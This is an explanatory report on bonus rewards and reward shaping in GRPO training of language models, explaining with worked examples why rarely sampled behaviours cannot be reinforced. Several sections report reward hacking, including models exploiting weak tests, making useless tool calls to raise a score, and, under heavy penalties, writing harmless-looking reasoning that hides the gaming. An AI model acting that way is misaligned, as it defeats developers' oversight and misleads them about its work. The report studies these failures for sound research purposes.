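# Bonus rewards for rare behaviours in language models: why they fail when the behaviour almost never occurs, and how steering compares

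## How reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour, and what reward shaping means

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model answers a prompt several times, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing an ideal one, such as mathematics and programming.

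Developers often want more from a model than correct answers. For example, a developer building a tool for researchers might have a model that solves most mathematics problems but explains nearly all of them as if to a beginner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *VSPO*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They counted an explanation as expert-level if it used professional language, formal notation and compact derivations, and left out routine steps. The model initially answered 75.1% of problems correctly on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning. A second language model scored its explanations for expertise, with higher scores meaning a more expert style, and the average was only 26.5.

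The obvious remedy is to keep the *main reward*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and add a *bonus reward* when the explanation reads like an expert's. Zhang and colleagues call this reward shaping and use it as a baseline for their own method, which steers the model's internal activations. The bonus scores a response only after the model has written it, so it does nothing to make the model write an expert explanation in the first place. How much that matters depends on the details of the training loop.

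### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that picks the next action. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). Choosing a token only appends it to the text, so all the randomness lies in the model's choices.

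The bonus-reward baseline and VSPO both build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The algorithm draws a prompt from the training set, say an algebra problem.
2. The current model writes a group of separate responses to it. Each complete response is a *rollout*. DeepSeek used 64 per question.
3. A reward function scores every rollout.
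4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group and converts it into an *advantage*, which is positive for rollouts above the group's average and negative for those below.
5. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the tokens in positive-advantage rollouts become more probable and those in negative-advantage rollouts less so. The next round samples from the updated model.

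An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the model answers the algebra problem four times and gets it right on the first and last attempts. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5.

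| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.577 and advantages of ±0.87. The signs are the same either way. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal.

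An advantage measures only how a rollout's reward compares with the others in its group, so adding 10 to all four rewards would leave the last column of the table unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes rare successes count for more. If one rollout in 64 is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, while each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The bias might help a developer teach a rare behaviour, since training would strongly reinforce a single successful rollout, but the model has to produce that rollout first.

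When GRPO scores only finished responses, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A clumsy phrase in a correct solution therefore gains probability along with the decisive step, and such accidents average out only over many groups. GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. For each token, it divides the new probability by the probability at the time of sampling, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It stops counting gains once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout by more than 20 percent brings no further gain.

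### The KL penalty

That limit applies to a single batch. Over thousands of rounds the model can still drift a long way, and many developers add a second restraint, the *KL penalty*. It charges the model for moving its distribution away from that of a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is to maximise the average of

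$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under that model to its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical.

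A common way to estimate the penalty for departing from the reference model is to multiply $\beta$ by the logarithm of the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities. If training raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.2, that logarithm is about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the value DeepSeek used, the penalty for that token is about 0.09. The penalty grows with the ratio, so it is largest when training makes common a behaviour that the reference model almost never shows.

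Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the model finds high-scoring responses that nobody wanted, and to keep the model's language fluent. DeepSeek put the penalty directly in the training objective instead of the reward to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages.

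Researchers disagree about whether GRPO needs this penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) traces the penalty to training on human preferences, where a learned model supplies the reward and becomes unreliable far from its training data. The paper argues that without such a reward model, the penalty may be unnecessary and may hold learning back. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) supports keeping the penalty. In its controlled tests, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, and error rose as training went on. Those tests trained models from scratch and measured drift from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, so they provide little evidence about a pretrained model tied to a fixed reference. The original reason for the penalty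 is still relevant to a bonus reward. A program can check whether an answer is correct, but a language model usually has to judge whether an explanation is expert, and that judge can be fooled much as a learned reward model can.

### Two practices called reward shaping

The term "reward shaping" is older than language models, and it originally meant nearly the opposite of what the developer in the opening case is doing. In classical reinforcement learning, shaping helps a learner reach the same goal faster. A robot rewarded only for opening a drawer may take a long time to succeed even once, so the designer adds small rewards for getting closer. Bahrpeyma (2026) states in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner trains on the task reward plus the shaping term but is judged on the task reward alone.

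Careless payments can wreck the task. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the payment again and again without reaching its destination. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment that rules this out. The designer chooses a function $\phi$, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number for how promising it looks. Each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns an extra

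$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their theorem is that adding $F$ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks and however the environment behaves. A poor potential may slow learning down, but it cannot redirect it.

The proof is a matter of cancellation. Over three moves, from $s_0$ to $s_3$, the discounted payments add up to

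$$\big(\gamma\phi(s_1)-\phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\phi(s_2)-\phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\phi(s_3)-\phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\phi(s_3)-\phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain, however many moves there are. If the task has an end, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the last term. If the task runs forever, the last term shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The sum is then $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting point. Every policy's total shifts by this same constant, so their ranking doesn't change, and riding in circles earns nothing extra. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the designer can assume nothing about the environment or the original reward, payments of this form are the only ones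 sure to be safe, apart from simple rescaling.

In a mathematics solution, the potential might be 0.3 for each correct intermediate result. With $\gamma$ at 1, the usual choice for language models, a rollout that finds two such results receives +0.3 for each and $-0.6$ at the end. These shaping rewards give early hints but sum to zero, so they help only a learner that credits individual steps. They would be useless for GRPO with a single total reward per rollout, because all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to each total, and the algorithm removes it when it subtracts the group mean.

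In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the total reward with a bonus for expert explanation is $x + \alpha y$, where $x$ is the main reward, $y$ measures the behaviour and $\alpha$ is the weight the developer gives $y$. If the bonus were written as a potential, that potential would have to equal $\alpha y$ on the finished response, but the theorem requires it to be zero there. The sum along the rollout would then keep a term that differs from one response to another.

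The developer wants that surviving term. Under the main reward alone, a correct beginner's explanation and a correct expert one both score 1, and the bonus breaks the tie. The bonus can also change which policy is best. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it explains plainly and 60% of the time when it writes like an expert. Under the main reward, the plain style scores higher on average, 0.75 to 0.60. With a bonus of 0.5 for expert style, the expert policy scores higher, 1.10 to 0.75. The best policy is now less accurate, which the developer may or may not have intended.

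The literature on language models often uses "reward shaping" both for rewards that help a model learn a fixed goal and for rewards that add a new one. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes reward shaping as guiding a model "without substantially altering the optimal policy", but its examples include rewards for response length, format and style. A style reward is usually meant to change which policy is optimal. Clay and colleagues use the term for partial credit. They train a model to produce one particular sentence and reward it for coming close. Their goal stays fixed, as in classical reward shaping, but their rewards are not differences of potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not cover them. The bonus rewards discussed in this report add a new objective, and no theorem guarantees that the best policy for the old objective remains optimal.

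### Base rates and sparse rewards

The *base rate* of a behaviour is the probability that the model shows it in a rollout before training for it begins. A developer can sometimes measure it by counting the rollouts that show the behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions with a misleading statement attached, it still reached the right answer 23.6% of the time. But that figure is an average over questions, and for many of them no rollout in the group reached the right answer.

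The base rate of expert explanation is harder to estimate. The 26.5 in the opening case is an average, which a model could reach by explaining everything plainly or by mixing very plain explanations with a few brilliant ones. The spread of scores is more informative. The original model's scores fell in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary sampling rarely produces the expert style. An exact rate would still depend on the minimum score the developer sets for an explanation to count as expert.

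A low base rate tends to produce a *sparse reward*, one that has the same value, such as zero, for almost every rollout. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, explain that when robots learn from sparse rewards, all unsuccessful attempts earn the same total, so the learner has nothing to guide its search until it reaches the goal by chance. Some authors also call a reward sparse when it arrives only at the end of a response, but such a reward can still vary between rollouts. In the worked example, the correctness reward arrives at the end but splits the group evenly into right and wrong, so GRPO has different rewards to compare.

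A *graded reward* gives partial credit for coming closer to the target. The developer might reward each explanation in proportion to the judge's score, rather than rewarding only those that pass as expert, so a slightly more formal explanation would get a slightly larger reward. Graded rewards take more work to get right, and Yang and colleagues warn that they can teach a model to imitate surface features of good reasoning, such as transition words, without reasoning well.

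How sparse a reward is depends on the model as well as the reward. A yes-or-no bonus for expert style is sparse if the model almost never writes that way, but informative if it does so half the time. A developer can therefore change the reward so that near misses count, or use steering to make the behaviour appear more often in the samples. A *steering vector* is a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Adding the vector while the model writes makes a chosen behaviour more or less likely, so a developer can get expert-style rollouts from a model that would rarely produce them otherwise.

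## How a bonus for a behaviour is designed and scored

To add a bonus reward, a developer needs a detector to measure whether, or how strongly, a response shows the behaviour. The developer then converts the detector's output into a number, weights it against the main reward, and decides whether wrong answers can earn the bonus. A poor choice at any of these steps can teach the model a behaviour that only resembles the intended one.

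### From a behaviour to a number

The simplest detectors are rules in code. A program can look for a required tag, count tokens, or count how often the model called a tool. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) uses a typical reward of this kind for mathematics:

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.15\,F + 0.1\,T + 0.05\,P$$

$C$ scores the final answer. The other three terms reward the right answer format, the presence of a reasoning section, and the absence of text after the answer. Formatting cannot outweigh correctness, because a wrong answer with perfect formatting earns 0.3 and a correct answer with the worst formatting earns 0.7.

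A bonus that depends on how often a behaviour occurs needs more thought, because more of the behaviour is not always better. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that can crop and process images while it reasons. Its tool score is low for no tool calls, highest for one, and gradually lower with each further call. This score has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, correctness has 0.5, the quality of the reasoning has 0.3, and a separate bonus for using tools at all has 0.1.

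For expert explanations, the detector is an LLM judge, a language model that scores each response. Zhang and colleagues have theirs give a whole number from 0 to 100, based on the marks of expert style from the opening case, the level of abstraction, and how much the response sounds like a lesson. They instruct it to ignore whether the answer is right.

As formulas, the graded and yes-or-no rewards described earlier turn a judge's score $s$ into a behaviour score $y$ like this:

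$$y = \frac{s}{100} \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \ge 70\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues used 70 as the minimum score for expert examples when they built their steering vector. With a graded bonus, an explanation whose score rises from 26 to 31 gains 0.05, while a yes-or-no bonus gives nothing to any explanation that scores below 70.

Judges also take a lot of compute. With 64 prompts per training step and eight rollouts per prompt, a judge has to score 512 responses per step, or 51,200 over a 100-step run.

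### Length penalties

Length is the secondary behaviour that developers have most often written into the reward. Kimi k1.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2025, compared each rollout with the others in its group. If $n_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, the length score is

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

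A correct rollout receives $\lambda_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong rollout receives $\lambda_i$ only when it is negative, so the model gains nothing by being brief and wrong. L1, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced the same year, instead puts a target length $n^*$ in the prompt and charges for missing it in either direction:

$$R = x - \alpha\,|n - n^*|$$

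With $\alpha$ at 0.0003, a response that misses its target by 500 tokens loses 0.15.

Several designs since Kimi k1.5 penalise only responses that are too long, and Yang and colleagues describe three of them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, starts its penalty at a threshold length and increases it as the response gets longer. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response past a hard limit, and lowers the limit with each round of training. LEASH adjusts the weight of its length penalty, raising it while responses exceed the target length and lowering it when they fall short.

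Every response has a length, and rollouts in a group almost always differ in it, so these penalties nearly always produce reward differences that GRPO can use, unlike a bonus for expert style. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a bonus can teach a behaviour that rarely appears in rollouts.

### Whether wrong answers can earn the bonus

The plain sum $x + \alpha y$ pays for the behaviour whether or not the answer is right. If the developer pays only on correct rollouts, and the main reward $x$ is 1 or 0, the total becomes

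$$R = x\,(1 + \alpha y)$$

If the weight is above 1, the plain sum gives a wrong answer in full expert style a higher score than a correct answer in plain style. The second formula always gives a wrong answer zero.

Paying for wrong answers can still be useful when the goal is variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward every rollout for differing from the rest of its group. They average the model's last-layer activations over a response to get a vector $h$, and set the total reward to

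$$R = x + \beta\,h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the vectors of the whole group, and the added term is large when $h$ points in a direction that the other responses barely cover. Unusual wrong answers receive it too. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a model trained with this term did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model did with 256.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, reward novelty only when the answer is correct. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the model's reasoning. On the mathematics problems, passages proposing a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per response, and passages abandoning an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08.

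Their bonus uses a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For each rollout, they take the 100 tokens that the frozen copy finds least probable and average their negative log-probabilities to get a novelty score $s$. They then compare $s$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the correct rollouts for the same prompt:

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1\cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right)\quad\text{for correct rollouts only}$$

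Clipping keeps the fraction between −2 and 2, so the bonus adds or subtracts at most 0.2. A correct but routine solution loses a little reward. If a group has only one correct rollout, that rollout's score equals the mean, so it gets no bonus.

With the bonus, the model abandoned failing approaches about as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and its use of tentative ideas recovered to about 60% of the earlier rate. It solved 36 of the 100 problems in OlymMATH-Hard at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29 for ordinary training. Its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 2.8% to 3.2%. On the training puzzles, at the checkpoint that did best in mathematics, accuracy on Bridges fell from 79.5% without the bonus to 46.0% with it, while accuracy on Pattern rose from 53.5% to 66.7%. The gain of seven problems is modest, and all these results come from one base model.

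A third option is to tie the size of the bonus to the main reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for writing responses that it finds improbable itself. Their curiosity score $B$ is the average negative log-probability of a response's tokens under the current model, and the total reward is

$$R = r + \omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $r$ is the main reward, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\omega$ is a weight that changes during training. Suppose $\kappa$ is 4 and $\omega$ is 1. A correct answer with a reward of 1 can then receive a curiosity bonus of at most 0.25. If wrong answers score 0, their cap is also 0, so only correct answers can receive a bonus. If wrong answers score −1, the bonus can raise their total to at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues added the cap because a model with an unlimited bonus could increase its reward by writing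 improbable text of poor quality.

Their bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 with GRPO alone to 50.6. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. A high bonus weight that dropped abruptly partway through training gave the full gain, while a constant weight left the average at 48.2.

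### Bonuses that raised a seldom-used behaviour

The closest match to the developer's problem is *Pixel Reasoner* (2025), in which Su, Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to use tools while reasoning, either to zoom in on parts of an image or to pick out frames of a video. The original model had little skill at this, so they first fine-tuned it on 7,500 worked examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then made the model use the tools less and less, because its early attempts often failed and it could answer many of the training questions without them.

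They countered this with a bonus that switches itself off. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts for a question that use a visual tool, and $n$ the number of tool operations in one rollout. The reward is

$$R = x + \alpha\,\max(H - p,\,0)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{uses a tool}] + \beta\,\min(N - n,\,0)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the rollout uses a tool and 0 otherwise. The middle part pays for tool use only while $p$ is below the target $H$, and the last part charges for every operation beyond $N$. *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework that reimplements the method, sets $H$ to 0.3, $N$ to 1, $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to 0.05. If one rollout in ten uses a tool, each of those rollouts earns an extra 0.10. At three in ten the bonus is zero. A rollout with three operations loses 0.10.

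The finished model scored 84% on V\*, a test of finding small details in images, which was the best result for an open model at the time. Worked examples had first established tool use, and the bonus then helped maintain it. That order matters because, although the bonus approaches its maximum of 0.15 as tool use approaches zero, no rollout can earn it if the model never uses tools. Before reinforcement learning with the novelty bonus began, the puzzle model had likewise learned from worked examples to abandon failing approaches.

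Code in mathematical answers is the clearest case with a measured base rate. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, with one reward for the answer and another for its format. Before training, 35.1% of responses contained Python code, and afterwards all of them did. But the model didn't work through the code to reach its answers, so training spread the appearance of a computation. The behaviour was also far from rare before training, and almost any group of eight rollouts would include an example to reinforce.

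### How large the weight must be

For the wanted behaviour to spread, it must at least earn the most reward. Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for a simplified problem, in which the model chooses among a fixed list of responses $i$, each with a main reward $x(i)$ and a behaviour score $y(i)$. The target $i^*$ is the response with the highest behaviour score, and if several tie, the one among them with the highest main reward. It has the highest total $x + \alpha y$ whenever

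$$\alpha > \max_{i:\,y(i)<y(i^*)} \frac{\max\{x(i)-x(i^*),\,0\}}{y(i^*)-y(i)}$$

Each alternative that shows the behaviour less than the target has a ratio: the main reward that the model loses by choosing the target instead, divided by the behaviour score that it gains. The weight $\alpha$ must exceed the largest of these ratios. The proof only rearranges terms, since the target's total is higher if $\alpha$ times the gain in behaviour score is larger than the loss in main reward.

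The earlier example had a plain style that was right 75% of the time and an expert style that was right 60% of the time. We can add a semi-formal style that is right 72% of the time and has a behaviour score of 0.8, and treat each style as one option with its average reward.

| Style | Main reward $x$ | Behaviour $y$ | Total at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Total at $\alpha = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
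| Semi-formal | 0.72 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Expert | 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The expert style outscores the plain style only if the bonus weight is above $0.15/1 = 0.15$, and it outscores the semi-formal style only if the weight is above $0.12/0.2 = 0.6$. A weight of 0.5 was therefore enough when there were only two styles, but with three, the semi-formal style scores highest. The style that takes the highest weight to beat is usually a near miss that gets almost the full bonus and is right more often.

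Giving the bonus only on correct rollouts changes these numbers, because the expert style then receives it only 60% of the time. If correct and wrong answers within each style get the same behaviour score, the expert style earns more reward than the plain one when $0.60(1+\alpha) > 0.75$, which requires a weight above 0.25. It earns more than the semi-formal style when $0.60(1+\alpha) > 0.72(1+0.8\alpha)$, which requires a weight above 5. A developer who protects accuracy in this way may have to settle for a semi-formal model, though that may be acceptable.

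The definition of the target can also favour a wrong answer, because it ranks responses by behaviour first and correctness second, and the judge ignores correctness. Suppose the most expert-sounding response to a problem scores 0.95 and is wrong, and the next scores 0.90 and is right. The condition then treats the wrong response as the target and requires a weight above $1/0.05 = 20$ to make it win. The wrong response should not win, so a developer with a finely graded judge needs an upper limit on the weight as well as a lower one.

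The designs above mostly use weights between 0.05 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues give no value for $\alpha$ when describing their bonus baseline, so readers cannot check whether it met the condition in their proof. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the effect of a given weight. The condition only determines which response is best, and the model may never sample that response.

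### What a judge's mistakes do when the behaviour is rare

So far the detector has been accurate. Suppose instead that 0.1% of rollouts are truly expert explanations, and that the judge recognises 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of all the others. That sounds like a good judge. Out of 100,000 rollouts:

- 100 are truly expert, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the judge flags 999 of them.

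The judge pays 1,089 bonuses, and 90 of them, or 8.3%, go to the real behaviour. In general, with base rate $p$, detection rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of bonuses that reach the real behaviour is

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

The same judge would give 91% of its bonuses to responses that show the behaviour if 10% of all responses showed it. If only 0.1% did, the judge's false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for even half of its bonuses to go to those responses.

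More training does not necessarily fix this. In the simplified setting of Zhang and colleagues' proof, each GRPO update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If real expert explanations and convincing imitations earn the same reward, their probabilities grow at the same rate, and the imitations remain about eleven times as likely. Even if training continued until nearly every response earned the bonus, about 92% of those responses would still be imitations. In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others, so the exact figure is only an illustration.

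The argument assumes that the judge makes the same mistake each time it sees the same kind of response. If its mistakes were random, a real expert explanation would earn the bonus 90% of the time and any other response 1% of the time, so training would favour real expert explanations. The known faults of LLM judges look more consistent than random. Yang and colleagues list biases towards responses in certain positions and towards longer responses, as well as limited reliability on complex factual questions. A model can learn to exploit a bias towards longer responses because the bias persists from one batch to the next.

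The level of the scores also depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B, score the same sets of responses. The model trained with steering to write expert explanations on MATH averaged 46.1 with Claude as judge and 65.8 with Qwen. If the bonus required a score of 60, a typical response would miss it under Claude but earn it under Qwen. Both judges ranked that model above one trained to imitate a teacher's answers, which supports the direction of the result. But Qwen3-4B is also the model the experiment set out to train, so it is a poor independent judge, and the check did not include the bonus baseline.

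A second judge can reduce false positives if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose the developer gives the bonus only when two judges both detect the behaviour, each judge has the error rates above, and their errors are independent. Together they would detect 81% of real cases and wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest, raising the share of bonuses that go to the real behaviour from 8% to 89%. Two language models that are both misled by technical vocabulary would do much worse.

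### How models game a bonus, and what developers have tried

Even a detector that runs code can score programs wrongly. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports an experiment in which some of the programming problems used in training had weak tests that let incorrect programs pass. Accuracy on a separate test set dropped suddenly midway through training. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs, or to write brute-force programs too slow for the real task. When tests instead rejected correct programs, training stalled at a lower level.

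Bonuses for behaviour encourage more direct gaming. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) describes models trained to process images by writing code. In its examples, a model keeps cropping an image after it has found the answer, to raise its cropping score slightly, or tries to rotate an image that is already upright. The detector correctly identifies tool use in both cases, but the developer wanted only useful tool use and the bonus rewarded any kind.

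The paper's remedy is to reward tool use when there is evidence that the tool helps. For each problem, it compares rollouts that use an optional tool with rollouts that don't. If the rollouts with the tool are correct more often, and at most one of the others is correct, each correct rollout with that tool earns an extra bonus. Any correct rollout that used an optional tool also earns a further bonus, so the reward can still encourage needless tool use.

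Other remedies limit how much a model can gain from a bad bonus. The cap in Dai and colleagues' formula and the target rate in *Pixel Reasoner* both do this. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for small grid-world games. They often found a related problem, "reward flooding", in which small repeated bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing the task. A bonus given only once per attempt avoids this accumulation, though it can still change which strategy earns the most reward.

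Wang and colleagues also check for an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, and send the reward code back for revision when they find this. In one game, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with revised rewards. It is less clear how much the checks contributed, because when the first draft of the reward code had the same instructions and warnings, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. The check is easy to apply to language models. A developer can plot the bonus and the accuracy separately and look for a bonus that climbs while accuracy stalls. This would not catch a model that stays accurate while faking expert style, so somebody also has to read the responses.

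Researchers have also tried to fix the scorer. Yang and colleagues describe Cooper, which updates the reward model alongside the policy so that the policy can't keep exploiting a fixed weakness. They also describe PURM, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of a single number and so shows where the reward model is uncertain. Both methods apply to learned reward models, so a developer who uses an off-the-shelf LLM judge would need an equivalent, such as changing the rubric during training or withholding the bonus when repeated scores differ.

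Punishing the gaming directly can backfire. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised undesirable patterns in a model's written reasoning. Light pressure sometimes improved performance, but under heavy pressure the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning that concealed the gaming. Yang and colleagues point out that every extra reward term gives the model something new to exploit. This applies to penalties as well as bonuses.

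## Why a behaviour that is not sampled cannot be reinforced

A large enough bonus makes the rare behaviour the highest-scoring one, and the KL penalty for adopting it is small, so neither explains why the bonus fails when the behaviour almost never occurs.

### What the objective asks for

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the distribution that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. With penalty strength $\beta$, it is

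$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response starts from its probability under the reference model, and its reward then multiplies that probability by an exponential factor. Suppose a bonus $b$ goes to every response that shows the behaviour, and the main reward is the same with or without it. If the base rate is $p$ and the rate at the optimum is $p^*$, then

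$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\,b/\beta}$$

A behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999, so the bonus has to multiply those odds by 9,999 to raise the rate to 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.01, this takes a bonus of $0.01 \times \ln 9{,}999$, or about 0.09. With DeepSeek's $\beta$ of 0.04, it takes about 0.37. Rarer behaviours need only a little more, because the required bonus grows with the logarithm of the odds against the behaviour. At $\beta = 0.01$, a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million needs a bonus of 0.14.

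The behaviour can even lower accuracy somewhat. If expert explanations of a problem are right 60% of the time and plain ones 75%, the odds of an expert explanation at the optimum are multiplied by a further factor of only about 0.8, because the optimal policy still produces the correct expert explanations and drops only the wrong ones.

A bonus of ordinary size therefore gives training a sensible target. But the formula describes the result of exact optimisation, and GRPO learns only from the responses the model samples.

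### How often the behaviour turns up

If each rollout shows the behaviour with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. The earlier example run of 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, has 6,400 groups and 51,200 rollouts.

| Base rate | Expected occurrences in the run | Share of groups with the behaviour | Expected number of such groups | Chance of at least one in the run |
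|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 512 | 7.7% | 494 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 5.1 | 0.08% | 5.1 | 99.4% |
| 0.0001% | 0.05 | 0.0008% | 0.05 | 5% |

These figures are for a fixed base rate. If the rate started at 1%, training could raise it early and later batches would contain more examples of the behaviour, but at one in a million, 19 out of 20 runs would end without a single example.

A yes-or-no reward provides a learning signal only when a group contains at least one rollout that earns it and one that does not. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of this as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size and $p$ is the success rate. This is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. Ordinary correctness rewards mostly have higher success rates. When the rate is between 20% and 80%, which *DRIFT* (2026) adopts as medium difficulty, at least 83.2% of groups of eight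 provide a signal. Even so, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four while Qwen3.5-9B trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 69% of them provided no signal because all four rewards were equal.

Raising the bonus has no effect on a group in which no rollout shows the behaviour. Suppose the four rollouts in the earlier algebra example are all plain explanations. None earns the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 gives them the same rewards and advantages as a bonus of 0.1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the gradient comes entirely from the contrast between rollouts in a group. If all four plain answers are wrong, there is no contrast, and the group contributes no gradient.

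When the behaviour does appear, GRPO gives it the extra weight that any lone success in a group receives. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), successes by pure luck get the same large weight. An imperfect judge makes the problem much worse by adding false successes. At a base rate of 0.01%, the judge from the earlier example would flag about 517 rollouts over the run, and fewer than five of them would contain the behaviour.

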